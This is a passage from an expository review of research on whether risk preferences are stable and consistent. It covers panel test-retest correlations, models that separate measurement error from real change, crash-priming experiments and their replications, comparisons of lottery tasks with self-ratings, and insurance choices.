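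Bagaïni and colleagues searched for panels, which are surveys that return to the same people repeatedly, and found 101. They kept 33 and excluded most of the rest because the survey had no suitable measure of risk preference or never repeated it. Because some panels ran in several countries, the 33 panels provided 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents and 358 different measures.

For each measure, Bagaïni and colleagues correlated people's scores in every pair of waves, so a panel with three waves gives three correlations. They did this separately for men and women and for each ten-year age group, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 answers and intervals longer than 20 years. This produced 74,264 test-retest correlations. Because the same people appear in many of them, they provide less evidence than that many independent correlations would. Before fitting their main model, the researchers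 averaged the correlations into 8,465 groups and allowed for this overlap.

Nearly all of the correlations come from self-reports, 48,536 from frequency measures and 24,054 from propensity measures. Behavioural measures supplied only 1,674, about 2%, mostly over shorter intervals. Lottery tasks need long instructions, many choices and often real money, which is probably why so few panels have repeated one. Conclusions about the stability of lottery scores over ten or twenty years are therefore based on very little data.

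### Telling change from error

It takes three measurements to separate error from change, because real change builds up over time and random error does not. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) illustrates this with a measure whose reliability is 0.8. People's true scores correlate at 0.8 between the first and second waves, 0.4 between the second and third, and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 between the first and third. Error multiplies each correlation by 0.8, so the observed correlations are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256.

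If you multiply the two short-interval correlations, the product contains the reliability twice. The long-interval correlation contains it only once, so dividing by it leaves the reliability:

reliability = (0.64 × 0.32) / 0.256 = 0.8

The calculation assumes that all differences between people fade away eventually. After long enough, nobody could guess from today's scores who used to be cautious. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, developed a model without this assumption, in which some differences between people are permanent and others come and go. Bagaïni and colleagues applied it to risk preference. The model's formula for the correlation between two measurements taken t years apart is

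correlation = reliability × (change × (s^t − 1) + 1)

Reliability has its usual meaning. Change is the share of the reliable differences between people due to factors that can change. The last parameter, s, is how stable these factors are from one year to the next. If s is close to 1, they change slowly, and if it is close to 0, they are almost entirely different a year later. At t = 0, the correlation equals the reliability. As t grows, the correlation falls and levels off at reliability × (1 − change).

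For propensity measures, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61. Suppose that 30% of the reliable differences can change and that s is 0.8 (both values are only illustrations). The correlation after ten years is then

0.61 × (0.3 × (0.8^10 − 1) + 1) = 0.61 × 0.73 = 0.45

*Measuring Risk Preference* (Bagaïni, 2023) reports that Josef and colleagues (2016) followed self-rated risk taking in a large German panel for ten years and found correlations between 0.4 and 0.5.

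The table repeats the calculation for other intervals, and for behavioural measures, whose average reliability was 0.25.

| Years between measurements | Correlation without random error | Propensity measure (reliability 0.61) | Behavioural measure (reliability 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

In this example, measurement error alone lowers the correlation for self-ratings from 1 to 0.61, and ten years of real change lower it by another 0.16, to 0.45. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore comes from error, not from changes in people's attitudes.

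With waves five years apart, the simpler three-wave calculation would give a reliability of 0.49² / 0.45 = 0.53 for the self-ratings. This is somewhat too low because the calculation would treat some real change as error.

Bagaïni and colleagues also found that correlations fall less over time for behavioural measures than for self-reports. The two right-hand columns are calculated with the same rate of change, and the behavioural column falls less because it starts so low. A smaller fall therefore doesn't by itself show that lottery tasks capture something more lasting.

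### How well the scores hold up

The estimated reliabilities of propensity and frequency measures are almost the same on average, but the averages hide very different ranges.

| Kind of measure | Average reliability | 95% interval | Most reliable area | Least reliable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | recreation, 0.66 | work, 0.52 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | smoking, 0.91 | ethical risks, 0.18 |
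| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | investment, 0.33 | insurance, 0.21 |

Smoking's top rank is unsurprising because people know whether they smoke, and addiction keeps many of them smoking whatever their current attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues warn that frequency measures also reflect addiction and opportunity. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that smoking persists, but much weaker evidence that risk preference is stable.

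The figure for behavioural measures is low, especially since most of these measures combine many choices, while most propensity and frequency measures consist of a single question. Within each kind, measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one. The behavioural figure is also well below the 0.4 to 0.65 that Perez and colleagues found when people repeated a task within one session.

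I suspect part of this gap comes from what counts as error in each method. If Anna slept badly or has just paid a large bill, this may affect both of her scores in one session, so it looks like part of her true score. It will not affect her score a year later, and is then counted as random error. Anusic and Schimmack make a similar point about measures of mood, which they found less reliable than measures of personality because passing influences affect the answers. Some of the "error" in lottery tasks may therefore be a real attitude that lasts for a day. The tasks and participants also differ between the two sets of studies, and the panels can't show how much each difference matters.

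For a researcher who wants to rank people by their lasting attitudes, the cause makes little difference. If errors on different days are independent, the average of five behavioural scores with a reliability of 0.25 has a reliability of about 0.63. Anna would have to do the lottery task on five separate days to be measured about as dependably as by one ordinary question about her willingness to take risks. Asking her five times on the same day would help less, because the bad night would affect all five scores. (Dependably does not mean correctly, since she may simply have a lasting habit of circling high numbers.)

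Bagaïni and colleagues reanalysed older data on personality with the same model. Self-reported risk preference was somewhat less stable on average than major personality traits such as the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe people. Behavioural measures were less reliable than every other measure in the comparison, including measures of mood. In the original analysis by Anusic and Schimmack, about 83% of the reliable differences in personality traits were permanent, compared with roughly half for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. On present evidence, self-rated risk preference looks like a personality trait that is slightly less stable than the major ones, but a score from a single lottery task doesn't look like a trait or a good measure of one.

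Rankings of people by propensity score are more stable in middle age than among the young or the old, as are rankings by personality. Rankings by how much people smoke, drink and use drugs show the same pattern. Young adults finish school, move and start jobs at different times, so it makes sense that they change rank more often. Bagaïni and colleagues found no noticeable age pattern for behavioural measures, but with so few data and so much error they might well have missed one. Stability did not differ much between men and women.

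The characteristics recorded for each correlation, including which panel it came from, together explained about half of the variation in the 74,264 correlations. The panel contributed the most, almost 19 percentage points, which reflects features of each survey that were not recorded separately, such as how carefully its staff collected the data. The area of life contributed 13.5 points and the kind of measure 4.2. A correlation from one panel may therefore depend as much on how that survey works as on how stable risk preference is.

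### Getting older

None of these correlations can show whether people become more cautious as they age, because a shift that everyone shares leaves them unchanged.

Bagaïni examined average levels separately. In longitudinal studies, self-rated willingness to take risks declined with age in several areas of life. Most theories predict this decline. One holds that the brain's dopamine system weakens with age, making large rewards less exciting and less worth a gamble. But Bagaïni and her co-authors did not find the decline when they combined published comparisons of younger and older people on behavioural tasks.

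It is unclear whether people become more cautious with age. Random answers could hide a decline in risk taking on the tasks. Andersson and colleagues found that age was strongly related to how randomly people answered, and on a list like Holt and Laury's, random answers make cautious people look less cautious than they are. The tasks are also mostly about money, and a 70-year-old who has given up skiing may have no reason to refuse a small gamble. Older people may also rate themselves as cautious because they compare themselves with how they used to be. The panel data can't distinguish these explanations, although estimating each person's error rate on a task could rule out the first.

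The studies of self-ratings also differ in design, because they followed the same people as they aged. A comparison of 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds in the same year involves people who differ in history as well as age, and those histories may have had lasting effects on their attitudes.

### Living through a crash

Malmendier and Nagel (2011) found that people who had lived through low stock returns early in life were less willing to take risks even decades later, according to the summary in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015). They were also more pessimistic about future returns.

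People who expect shares to fall will buy few of them, however much they enjoy risk. A crash also makes people poorer, threatens their jobs and makes prices less predictable, all of which can affect what they buy even if their taste for risk stays the same. Many households adjust their investments slowly, so what they own today may reflect what they wanted years ago.

Asking people about a lottery with known odds avoids some of these problems. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) presented a hypothetical lottery to customers of an Italian bank in 2007 and again in 2009, after the financial crisis. The customers' certainty equivalents, the sure sums they considered as good as the lottery, were lower the second time. Expectations about the stock market shouldn't explain the drop, because the lottery's odds were stated. But the customers' wealth and experience of losses had also changed, so the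 researchers had to control for these as well as they could.

In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann instead imposed a loss experimentally, changing only participants' wealth and holding their expectations about risk and return fixed. The loss had no significant effect on their risk preferences. This counts against the simplest explanation of the Italian results, that people become more risk-averse because they have less money, though losing money in an experiment is not the same as losing your savings.

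The same difficulty is worse in studies of disasters and wars. Schildberg-Hörisch includes natural catastrophes among the shocks that can change risk preferences, and Cohn and colleagues conclude from a small but growing literature that traumatic events can have considerable effects. But researchers have rarely measured the victims' preferences beforehand. They usually have to compare people in a damaged town with people in an undamaged one, and the most cautious residents of the damaged town may have moved away before anyone interviewed them. If so, the disaster will appear to have made people more willing to take risks. A panel survey that had covered both towns before the disaster would provide much better evidence.

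### Imagining a crash

Cohn and colleagues ran an experiment to try to isolate the psychological effect of a stock market crash. They set up a mobile laboratory at a financial trade fair and recruited 162 financial professionals. They randomly assigned each participant to see an invented chart of either a booming or a collapsing market, then asked five questions about how the participant would invest in that situation. This technique, called priming, brings an idea to mind to see how it affects later behaviour.

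The participants then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much to invest in a risky asset. They had a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times their investment, and otherwise lost it. They kept whatever they did not invest. (To limit costs, the experimenters paid out the earnings of one participant in five.) Those who had seen the boom invested 57.7% on average, and those who had seen the crash invested 45.2%, although wealth, odds and possible payoffs were identical for both groups. In a version with unknown odds, the shares were 50.3% and 41.9%, and the chart did not significantly change participants' guesses about the odds.

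Under constant relative risk aversion, someone who invests 57.7% has a coefficient of about 0.27, and someone who invests 45.2% has a coefficient of about 0.36. Both would switch in row 6 of Holt and Laury's list, so the list would not have detected any difference between them. The two groups' averages differed by 0.42 standard deviations, which means that the groups overlapped a lot, and many people who saw the crash invested more than the average person who saw the boom.

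Cohn and colleagues thought that fear was responsible. The crash group reported more fear, and more fearful people invested less. In another experiment, they told participants to expect either painful or mild electric shocks while investing. Participants took fewer risks when they expected painful shocks, and this was due to the expectation rather than the shocks themselves.

Other researchers could not reproduce the effect of the charts outside the financial profession. König-Kersting and Trautmann (2018) used them with students and found no effect on investments and no systematic emotional reaction. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four experiments with 1,939 people on an American website for small paid online jobs. One experiment closely followed the original, and another used questions that made more sense to non-investors. In the third,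 participants described a time when they had lost or won money, and in the fourth, they memorised adjectives from a story about risk.

The table shows the difference in how much people invested after the negative version compared with the positive one, averaged over the tasks with known and unknown odds. The 95% intervals are calculated from the researchers' reported standard errors.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on share invested, in percentage points | 95% interval | Did the negative version increase fear? |
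|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, professionals | 162 | −9.8 | −18.0 to −1.6 | yes |
| Alempaki and colleagues, original charts | 294 | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 | no |
| Adapted questions, first wave | 391 | +2.5 | −2.9 to 8.0 | yes |
| Adapted questions, second wave | 402 | −0.2 | −5.6 to 5.3 | yes |
| Own loss or win | 451 | −3.1 | −7.9 to 1.8 | yes |
| Adjectives | 401 | −1.8 | −7.0 to 3.5 | no |

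The rows in which the prime affected emotions are the most informative. If the online participants had ignored the task, we would not expect them to invest differently. But people who described a loss reported more fear and felt much worse than those who described a win, and still invested about as much. Alempaki and colleagues did find that people who felt better in general took more risk, but this is only a correlation, and the primes that worsened mood did not noticeably reduce investment.

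Alempaki and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference: the original result was a fluke, it overstated a real effect, or it applies only to professional investors. Their experiments each had a probability close to 95% or higher of detecting an effect of the original size, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the null results. The average of the five online estimates, weighted by precision, is −1.3 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 1.1. An effect of two or three points would be compatible with both this interval and the wide one in the original study. I would bet on a small effect or none for most people. Professionals may be different, since a crash threatens their livelihood, but one sample of 162 isn't enough to tell.

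The online participants also played for much less money, at most about five dollars, and may have paid less attention. Cohn and colleagues argue that a real crash should have a stronger effect than a chart, so living through a crash might have an effect even if imagining one does not. That is plausible, but testing it requires data from real crises, when many other things change too.

### Stable ranks and moving levels

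Schildberg-Hörisch's proposal, a fairly stable usual level plus variation with age, shocks and passing states such as fear or weakened self-control, offers a way to fit these results together. Anna's score on a given day would then be

score = usual level + effect of age + effect of shocks + passing state + random error

Anna's usual self-rating might be 7. It might drift down to 6 by the time she is 60, drop to 5 for some years after a crash, and be 4 on a morning when she is frightened. If most people's ratings change in similar ways, Anna will remain bolder than her sisters.

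A crisis can affect people and still leave their ranks mostly unchanged, because only a very large shock disturbs a ranking much. Suppose a crash lowers the true scores of a randomly chosen half of the population by 0.42 standard deviations, the gap that Cohn and colleagues found, and doesn't affect the rest. The correlation between people's true scores before and after the crash would still be 0.98. For the correlation to fall to 0.73, the ten-year value in the example above, the crash would have to lower the affected half's scores by nearly 1.9 standard deviations. If people's ranks change that much in a decade, shared shocks of ordinary size can't be the main reason. The change must come mostly from things that happen to people one at a time, or from people reacting very differently to the same event.

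The proposal's claim about ranks would be wrong if people's scores decades apart were nearly unrelated after correction for error. The panels suggest that self-ratings are more strongly related than that. The question is still open for lottery tasks, because their scores contain a lot of error and few panels have repeated the tasks over long periods.

The part of the framework about levels is harder to refute, because some mixture of the many influences it covers could explain any rise or fall. As with Stigler and Becker's hypothesis, it becomes testable when a researcher specifies in advance which way a shock should move people, by how much and for how long. The experiments with charts of a crash were tests of this kind. Researchers predicted more fear and less investment, and the second prediction failed outside the original sample. That is evidence against one supposed temporary state,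 but it doesn't refute the framework as a whole.

### Preferences that follow a rule

Stigler and Becker use a stricter sense of stability, in which Anna's preference can vary only as a fixed function of her circumstances. Economists call such preferences state-dependent.

In *Lost in State Space*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured risk aversion in a representative sample of Danish adults and repeated the task with many of them over 17 months. People's risk attitudes varied somewhat but did not generally rise or fall. They depended on people's personal finances, so at least some of the variation seems to be systematic.

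The steady average doesn't help decide between this view and Schildberg-Hörisch's. Seventeen months is too short for much ageing, and if some people's finances improved while others' got worse, the effects on their risk preferences would cancel out in the average. The link between finances and risk preference is more useful, but causation could run in either direction. Risk-tolerant people may be more likely to lose money, or to make a lot of it, and someone's attitude to risk may change before their finances do.

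Random assignment can separate the effect of new opportunities on risk preference from the tendency of bolder people to obtain them. *Searching for Preference Stability in a State Dependent World* (2017) describes an experiment that changed some people's opportunities at random and measured risk preference, competitiveness and confidence over time. The researchers found that preferences differed considerably between people at any one time, which is hard to reconcile with Stigler and Becker's view that everyone has much the same tastes.

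On the state-dependent view, if Anna's income falls and later recovers, her risk preference should return to where it was, apart from measurement error. Schildberg-Hörisch's looser framework allows a shock to change risk preference permanently. A panel that followed people through unemployment and back into similar jobs could distinguish the two views. It would need several measurements before, during and after unemployment, because a single lottery score with a reliability of 0.25 is almost useless for judging whether any one person's preference has recovered.

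Malmendier and Nagel's result is a problem for a simple version of the rule, because a long slump in share prices still seemed to affect how cautious people were decades later. If risk preference depended only on present circumstances, two people of the same age, with the same wealth and prospects, should be equally cautious on average, even if only one of them grew up during the slump. A defender of the rule can reply that past experience is itself one of a person's circumstances, much as Stigler and Becker treated years of listening to music as a kind of capital. But Anna's past is longer every time a researcher measures her, so she would never be in the same circumstances twice, and no retest could show that her preference had changed. To keep the rule testable, its defenders would have to say which experiences count and how quickly their influence fades, and then check that answer on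 people whose scores they had not used to work it out.

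## Whether different measures of risk preference agree

Anna's conflicting results came from two different measures, a lottery task and a questionnaire, whereas a retest repeats the same measure. Finding out how unusual she is requires giving many people several measures each. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave six risk tasks with real money at stake to 1,507 people aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin.

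### Six tasks, one group of people

The last column of the table shows how many participants took more risk than a risk-neutral player, who always chooses the option with the highest average payoff.

| Task | What the participant does | Bolder than risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Balloons | Pumps up 30 simulated balloons, earning a point per pump but losing a balloon's points if it bursts | 0% |
| Price lists | Compares 56 lotteries with one that wins 15 points or loses 5 | 16% |
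| Adaptive lotteries | Makes 75 to 100 choices between lotteries that a computer adjusts to earlier answers | 23% |
| Holt and Laury's list | Chooses between two lotteries in each of ten rows | 24% |
| Marbles | Chooses between an even gamble and another one, shown as black and white marbles | 32% |
| Cards | Turns over cards that add points, until she stops or hits a card that subtracts points | 79% |

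The same people look cautious in the balloon task and mostly bold in the card task, partly because of how the tasks work. A balloon could burst at any point up to 128 pumps, so a risk-neutral player who knew this would stop at 64. Participants had to learn this from experience, and stopping early reduced their earnings only slightly. If every bursting point is equally likely, someone who stops at 40 pumps earns an average of 27.5 points per balloon, compared with 32 for someone who stops at 64, a difference worth about two cents in Berlin.

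Only 13% of the participants fell on the same side of the risk-neutral line in all six tasks. Pedroni and colleagues then randomly shuffled each task's scores among the participants, which removes any link between one person's scores, and 9% still fell on the same side in all six, so 13% is only slightly better than chance. The test is also harsh, because nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon task and only 21% were risk-averse in the card task. At most 21% could therefore have been on the same side in all six, even if everyone had kept exactly the same rank in every task.

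Participants' ranks are a fairer comparison, but they agreed only slightly better across tasks. The correlations between tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between the price lists and Holt and Laury's list, which both offer lotteries with stated odds. Holt and Laury's list correlated with the card task at only 0.06, so a participant's rank on one barely helped predict her rank on the other. All 15 correlations were positive, which is consistent with a weak attitude common to all six tasks. Pedroni and colleagues checked whether poor numeracy, measurement error or the need to learn about the balloons could explain the low correlations, but none explained much.

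### Fitting a richer model

Comparing a single score from each task may be misleading. Suppose Anna hates losing money but doesn't mind if her winnings vary. She will look cautious in a task with losses and bold in a task without them, though her attitude is the same in both. A model that treats losses separately could recover that attitude.

Pedroni and colleagues therefore turned to cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and don't take probabilities at face value. In this model, the value of an outcome x is

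v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ × |x|^α for a loss

where α is the person's sensitivity to larger amounts and λ is loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing 10 euros hurts twice as much as winning 10 euros pleases. A third parameter describes how the person weights probabilities. The researchers estimated all three for each participant, separately for the price lists, the adaptive lotteries and the cards.

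The estimates agreed even less than the raw scores had. Correlations between a person's parameters in different tasks were close to zero, none larger than about 0.12 in absolute value. The median λ was 1.36 and 1.64 in the two lottery tasks, so losses counted for more than gains. With the cards it was 0.43, so a loss counted for less than half as much as a gain of the same size. The median α was 0.62 and 0.86 in the lottery tasks, but only 0.10 with the cards. Someone with an α of 0.10 is barely sensitive to the amounts, since winning 600 points is worth only 1.5 times as much to them as winning 10 points, compared with about 34 times as much at an α of 0.86.

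This suggests that many people were not weighing up the cards in the way the model assumes. The researchers also tested which of three models best described each person in each task. One is expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each prize by its true probability, as in the earlier calculations for Holt and Laury's list. Another is the random model, in which people ignore the options.

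| Task | Prospect theory fits best | Expected utility fits best | Random choice fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Adaptive lotteries | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Cards | 55% | 9% | 36% |

Only 17% of the participants had the same best-fitting model in all three tasks, and that model was always prospect theory. If a person's model in one task were unrelated to her model in the others, we would expect 16% (0.81 × 0.36 × 0.55). Even among these apparently consistent participants, risk scores were no more strongly correlated than among everyone else.

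Pedroni and colleagues concluded that people probably construct their preferences during the task, using a strategy that suits its layout. The shift in typical values supports this, since random error alone would not turn loss aversion into its opposite. The low correlations between parameters are weaker evidence. Three parameters estimated from one person's choices in one task are likely to be noisy, and they mean little for people who chose at random. The best model may also depend on the task, because the test penalises complicated models and will therefore tend to favour expected utility over prospect theory when the lotteries do little to distinguish them.

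### Thirty-nine measures and a general factor

The same participants also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes and habits. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) analysed 39 measures from that day: 22 propensity measures (self-ratings), 9 behavioural measures and 8 frequency measures, such as scales for drinking, smoking and gambling. They removed the influence of age, sex and study centre before calculating the correlations.

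The behavioural measures correlated with one another at 0.08 on average, the propensity measures at 0.20, and the two kinds with each other at 0.06. Frey and colleagues also ranked every participant on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural measures, these averages were close to what random ranks would give.

The figure of 0.08 slightly understates how well the tasks agree. The six tasks that Pedroni and colleagues used correlate at about 0.16 on average. Frey and colleagues added others, including one that scores how often people sample a lottery before choosing and one that times their reactions to traffic situations. Pedroni and colleagues had left out the sampling task because it mainly measures how much people explore. A low correlation between exploring and choosing a risky lottery is not very surprising. However, the propensity measures also vary, and include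 scales for impulsivity and boredom, yet they still agreed with one another better than the tasks did.

To see whether one attitude lay behind all this, Frey and colleagues fitted a bifactor model, which splits each score into three parts:

score = a × R + b × specific factor + remainder

R is a general factor that can influence every measure. A specific factor influences only a few, for example those about health or driving. The loadings a and b indicate how strongly each factor relates to the measure. Suppose a self-rating loads 0.6 on R and a smoking scale loads 0.5. If they share nothing else, they will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Under the same assumption, a lottery task that loads 0.1 will correlate with the self-rating at 0.06.

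R explained much of the variance in several self-ratings and frequency measures, but little or none in the behavioural measures. The only factor that several tasks shared was specific to choices between lotteries. A stricter inclusion rule left 13 of the 39 measures, none of them behavioural.

R is considerably weaker than the general factor of intelligence. All the factors together explained 31% of the variance in the scores, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Frey and colleagues note that similar models explain 50% of the variance in intelligence tests and 62% in measures of mental disorder. Two people with the same R can therefore differ a lot in which risks they take.

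R was stable, though. When 109 participants repeated all the measures six months later, R had a test-retest correlation of 0.85 (given the sample size, the 95% interval is roughly 0.79 to 0.90). The average correlations for single measures were 0.68 for propensity, 0.65 for frequency and 0.46 for behavioural measures. We would expect R to be more stable than a single question, since it combines many answers and their errors partly cancel out. Frey and colleagues reply that combining measures doesn't guarantee greater stability, because the factor for lottery choices was hardly more stable than the lottery tasks. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, since that factor draws on only a few tasks and R draws on dozens of scores.

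### Preference or self-image

Every measure that loads strongly on R is a self-report. People who like to think of themselves as daring may rate themselves high on every scale and also remember taking more risks than they did. R would then measure a stable self-image, and a high retest correlation would not show that it measures a liking for risk.

Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, asked people in Germany what they had been thinking of when they rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Of 3,493 respondents, 2,510 wrote enough to classify. They most often mentioned investments, relationships, traffic and careers. Investments came up 771 times, riding a bicycle 172 times and buying a home 86 times. Gambling, which most laboratory tasks resemble, came up 119 times, and people regretted it more often than other risks.

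Most respondents said they had thought of their own experiences and behaviour. Fewer compared themselves with other people, so the worry that someone gives themselves a high rating only because the people around them are timid may apply to a minority. However, among those who named a risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% described one they had avoided. Cautious people have taken few risks that they could recall, and Arslan and colleagues found that they wrote less.

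Nine readers then guessed each respondent's rating from these notes alone. The median note was ten words long, and the average guess correlated with the actual rating at 0.27. For example, readers gave low ratings to someone who took out only fixed-rate loans and whose biggest risk of the year was trying a new restaurant. In the half of the study where respondents also wrote whether their risks had been worth it, the correlation was 0.33. Arslan and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge themselves from their past behaviour, much as they would judge somebody else. On this view, self-ratings have an advantage over observed behaviour, because only the person knows whether she took a risk gladly or because she had no alternative.

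The result shows that people's ratings fit their memories, but they wrote down the memories after choosing a rating. Anna could circle an 8 on impulse and then look for adventures that justify it, and a reader would still guess her rating correctly. Reports from people who know the respondent are better evidence, since friends have seen some of the behaviour themselves. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated with such reports at about 0.5, while behavioural tasks correlated with them at about 0.1. Friends may partly repeat what a person says about herself, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

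So R is probably a self-image based on real behaviour, but it isn't a preference parameter in the economist's sense. An older respondent in the German study named getting into the bathtub as a risk. If she rates herself a 6 with that in mind, and a young motorcyclist also rates himself a 6, their ratings don't show how much either would pay to avoid a coin toss. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* distinguishes self-reports, which draw on choices people have made in familiar settings, from tasks, which put them in a new one.

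### How much of the disagreement is error

The broadest comparison is by Bagaïni and colleagues, who calculated 65,432 correlations between different measures of risk preference, using 28 panels with 460,333 respondents. The average correlation was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two propensity measures, 0.21 between two frequency measures and 0.20 between two behavioural measures. Between measures of different kinds, it was about 0.1 or less.

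Error in both measures lowers all of these correlations. For propensity and behavioural measures, with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.1 / √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.26. For two behavioural measures, it is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for the other pairs, and for the averages from Basel and Berlin, with the six-month retest correlations in place of the reliabilities.

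| Pair of measures | Panels, observed | Panels, corrected | Basel and Berlin, observed | Basel and Berlin, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity and propensity | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Behavioural and behavioural | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Frequency and frequency | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Propensity and behavioural | about 0.1 or less | about 0.26 or less | 0.06 | 0.11 |
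| Propensity and frequency | about 0.1 or less | about 0.17 or less | 0.13 | 0.20 |

After the correction, self-ratings and tasks still disagree in both sets of data, but in the panels the tasks now seem to agree with one another very well. If the 0.80 estimate is right, the tasks largely measure the same thing, but imprecisely.

That number is hard to trust because dividing by something as small as 0.25 magnifies any error in the 0.25. Its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.34. At 0.34 the corrected correlation is 0.59, and at 0.17 it is 1.18, which is impossible. For this reason, some researchers, cited by Frey and colleagues, advise against correcting for error when a measure's reliability is below 0.7. When Frey and colleagues corrected their own correlations pair by pair, some of those between tasks grew enormously, but the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

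The reliability of 0.25 also counts passing states such as tiredness as error, even though these states raise the correlation between two tasks in the same interview. The right reliability for that comparison is closer to the one Perez and colleagues found within a single session. With a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is only 0.40.

The averages also combine very different measures. A panel may include two versions of nearly the same lottery question, which agree partly because they share a layout, and the behavioural measures in these panels all concern money. The tasks in Basel and Berlin were much more varied, which probably explains why their corrected average is 0.17 rather than 0.80. Two similar tasks from that study, the price lists and Holt and Laury's list, correlated at 0.34. If both have the average retest correlation of 0.46, the corrected value is 0.74. Both sets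 of data suggest that similar lottery tasks measure much the same thing and that tasks of different kinds do not.

Bagaïni and colleagues saw little support for the idea that unreliable measures are the main cause of the disagreement. Their full model explained 27.6% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life contributed 11.2 percentage points, whether they were the same kind of measure contributed 7.5, and reliability contributed less than 1.

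That result is about differences between pairs of measures, and measurement error could lower every correlation without producing any differences. Suppose every measure had a reliability of 0.25 and every true correlation were 0.8. Every observed correlation would then be 0.20, leaving no variation for reliability to explain. Reliability also matters much more for pairs with a high true correlation. Raising both reliabilities from 0.25 to 0.81 lifts the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.65 if the true correlation is 0.8, but only from 0.03 to 0.08 if it is 0.1. A regression that gives reliability a single effect for all pairs will miss most of this. The reliabilities are also estimates, and error in those estimates would make reliability look less important.

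Measurement error alone can't explain why self-ratings and frequency measures correlate so weakly. With average reliabilities of about 0.6, they could correlate at up to 0.6 if they captured the same attitude, but the observed average is about 0.1.

### Whether people know that their choices differ

A person whose choices conflict may have made a mistake or may have meant every choice. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking participants how risky they thought each decision was. They gave 198 students four tasks: Holt and Laury's list, collecting boxes that may contain a bomb, a list of choices between a lottery and various sure sums, and picking one lottery from a menu of six. They scaled the prizes so that a risk-neutral player would expect to earn about 12 euros in each task.

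The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, somewhat higher than in Basel and Berlin. But Holzmeister and Stefan argue that a correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable preferences, since it is unaffected by a shift that everyone shares and can be low merely because people have similar preferences.

They therefore compared the ranges of coefficients that fit each person's choices. If Anna's answers put her between 0.15 and 0.41 on one task and between 0.30 and 0.60 on another, the ranges overlap, so a single coefficient could explain both. Four tasks give six pairs to compare, and participants' ranges overlapped in an average of 2.8 of them, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who chose at random. Simulated people who chose independently in each task, but with the same overall distribution of choices as the real participants, produced results much like the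 real data.

However, the ratings of riskiness suggest that participants were not confused about how much risk they were taking. On average, they took the most risk with the menu of six lotteries, where the estimated coefficient was 0.39, and the least with the list of sure sums, where it was 0.84. They rated the riskiness of each decision from 1 to 7 straight after making it, and their average ratings were higher for the tasks in which they took more risk. Someone who wanted to take the same risk everywhere, but was misled by the layout without noticing, should have rated all four decisions as about equally risky. People with better numeracy or a better understanding of the tasks also did not choose more consistently. Holzmeister and Stefan also cite an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues (2015), in which only 8 of 78 participants wanted to change their decision when given the chance.

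This is good evidence against the idea that people choose differently only by mistake, but weaker evidence that they do so on purpose. A student who picks a lottery paying 24 euros or nothing can see that it is riskier than a sure 9 euros, whatever led her to pick it. If she avoided both ends of the menu out of habit, she could still rate her choice accurately. The pattern is also based on averages across four tasks, so it doesn't show that every participant knew how her choices differed.

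She may even have had a good reason to choose differently. In the bomb task she can end up with nothing, whereas in the list of sure sums she gets at least 5 euros. If the worst outcome matters to her in its own right, the tasks aren't equivalent for her, even if they look equivalent to an economist, and her different choices don't violate procedure invariance. Holzmeister and Stefan considered this explanation but couldn't confirm it with their data. They also tested whether participants chose more consistently when they saw both tasks as the same sort of decision, such as gambling or insurance, and found no sign that they did.

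### Insurance choices

Laboratory stakes are small, so people might act on their real preferences only when a decision matters. Insurance offers a test because many people make several such decisions with their own money. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) compared the deductibles that households had chosen for their car and their home. (The deductible is the part of any damage that customers pay themselves, and choosing a lower one raises the premium.) Given the prices and a household's chance of making a claim, each choice implies a range of risk aversion. They rejected the hypothesis that a household's risk aversion was the same in each choice. Many households seemed more cautious about their home than about their car.

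Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) found more agreement. They studied how much cover employees chose in each of five kinds of insurance offered through their employer, and how the same employees invested their retirement savings. People who chose more cover than others in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the other kinds, which suggests a general attitude to risk. Insurance choices were considerably less closely related to how people invested their retirement savings. The researchers estimated that up to 30% of the employees made choices that could be consistent across all six decisions.

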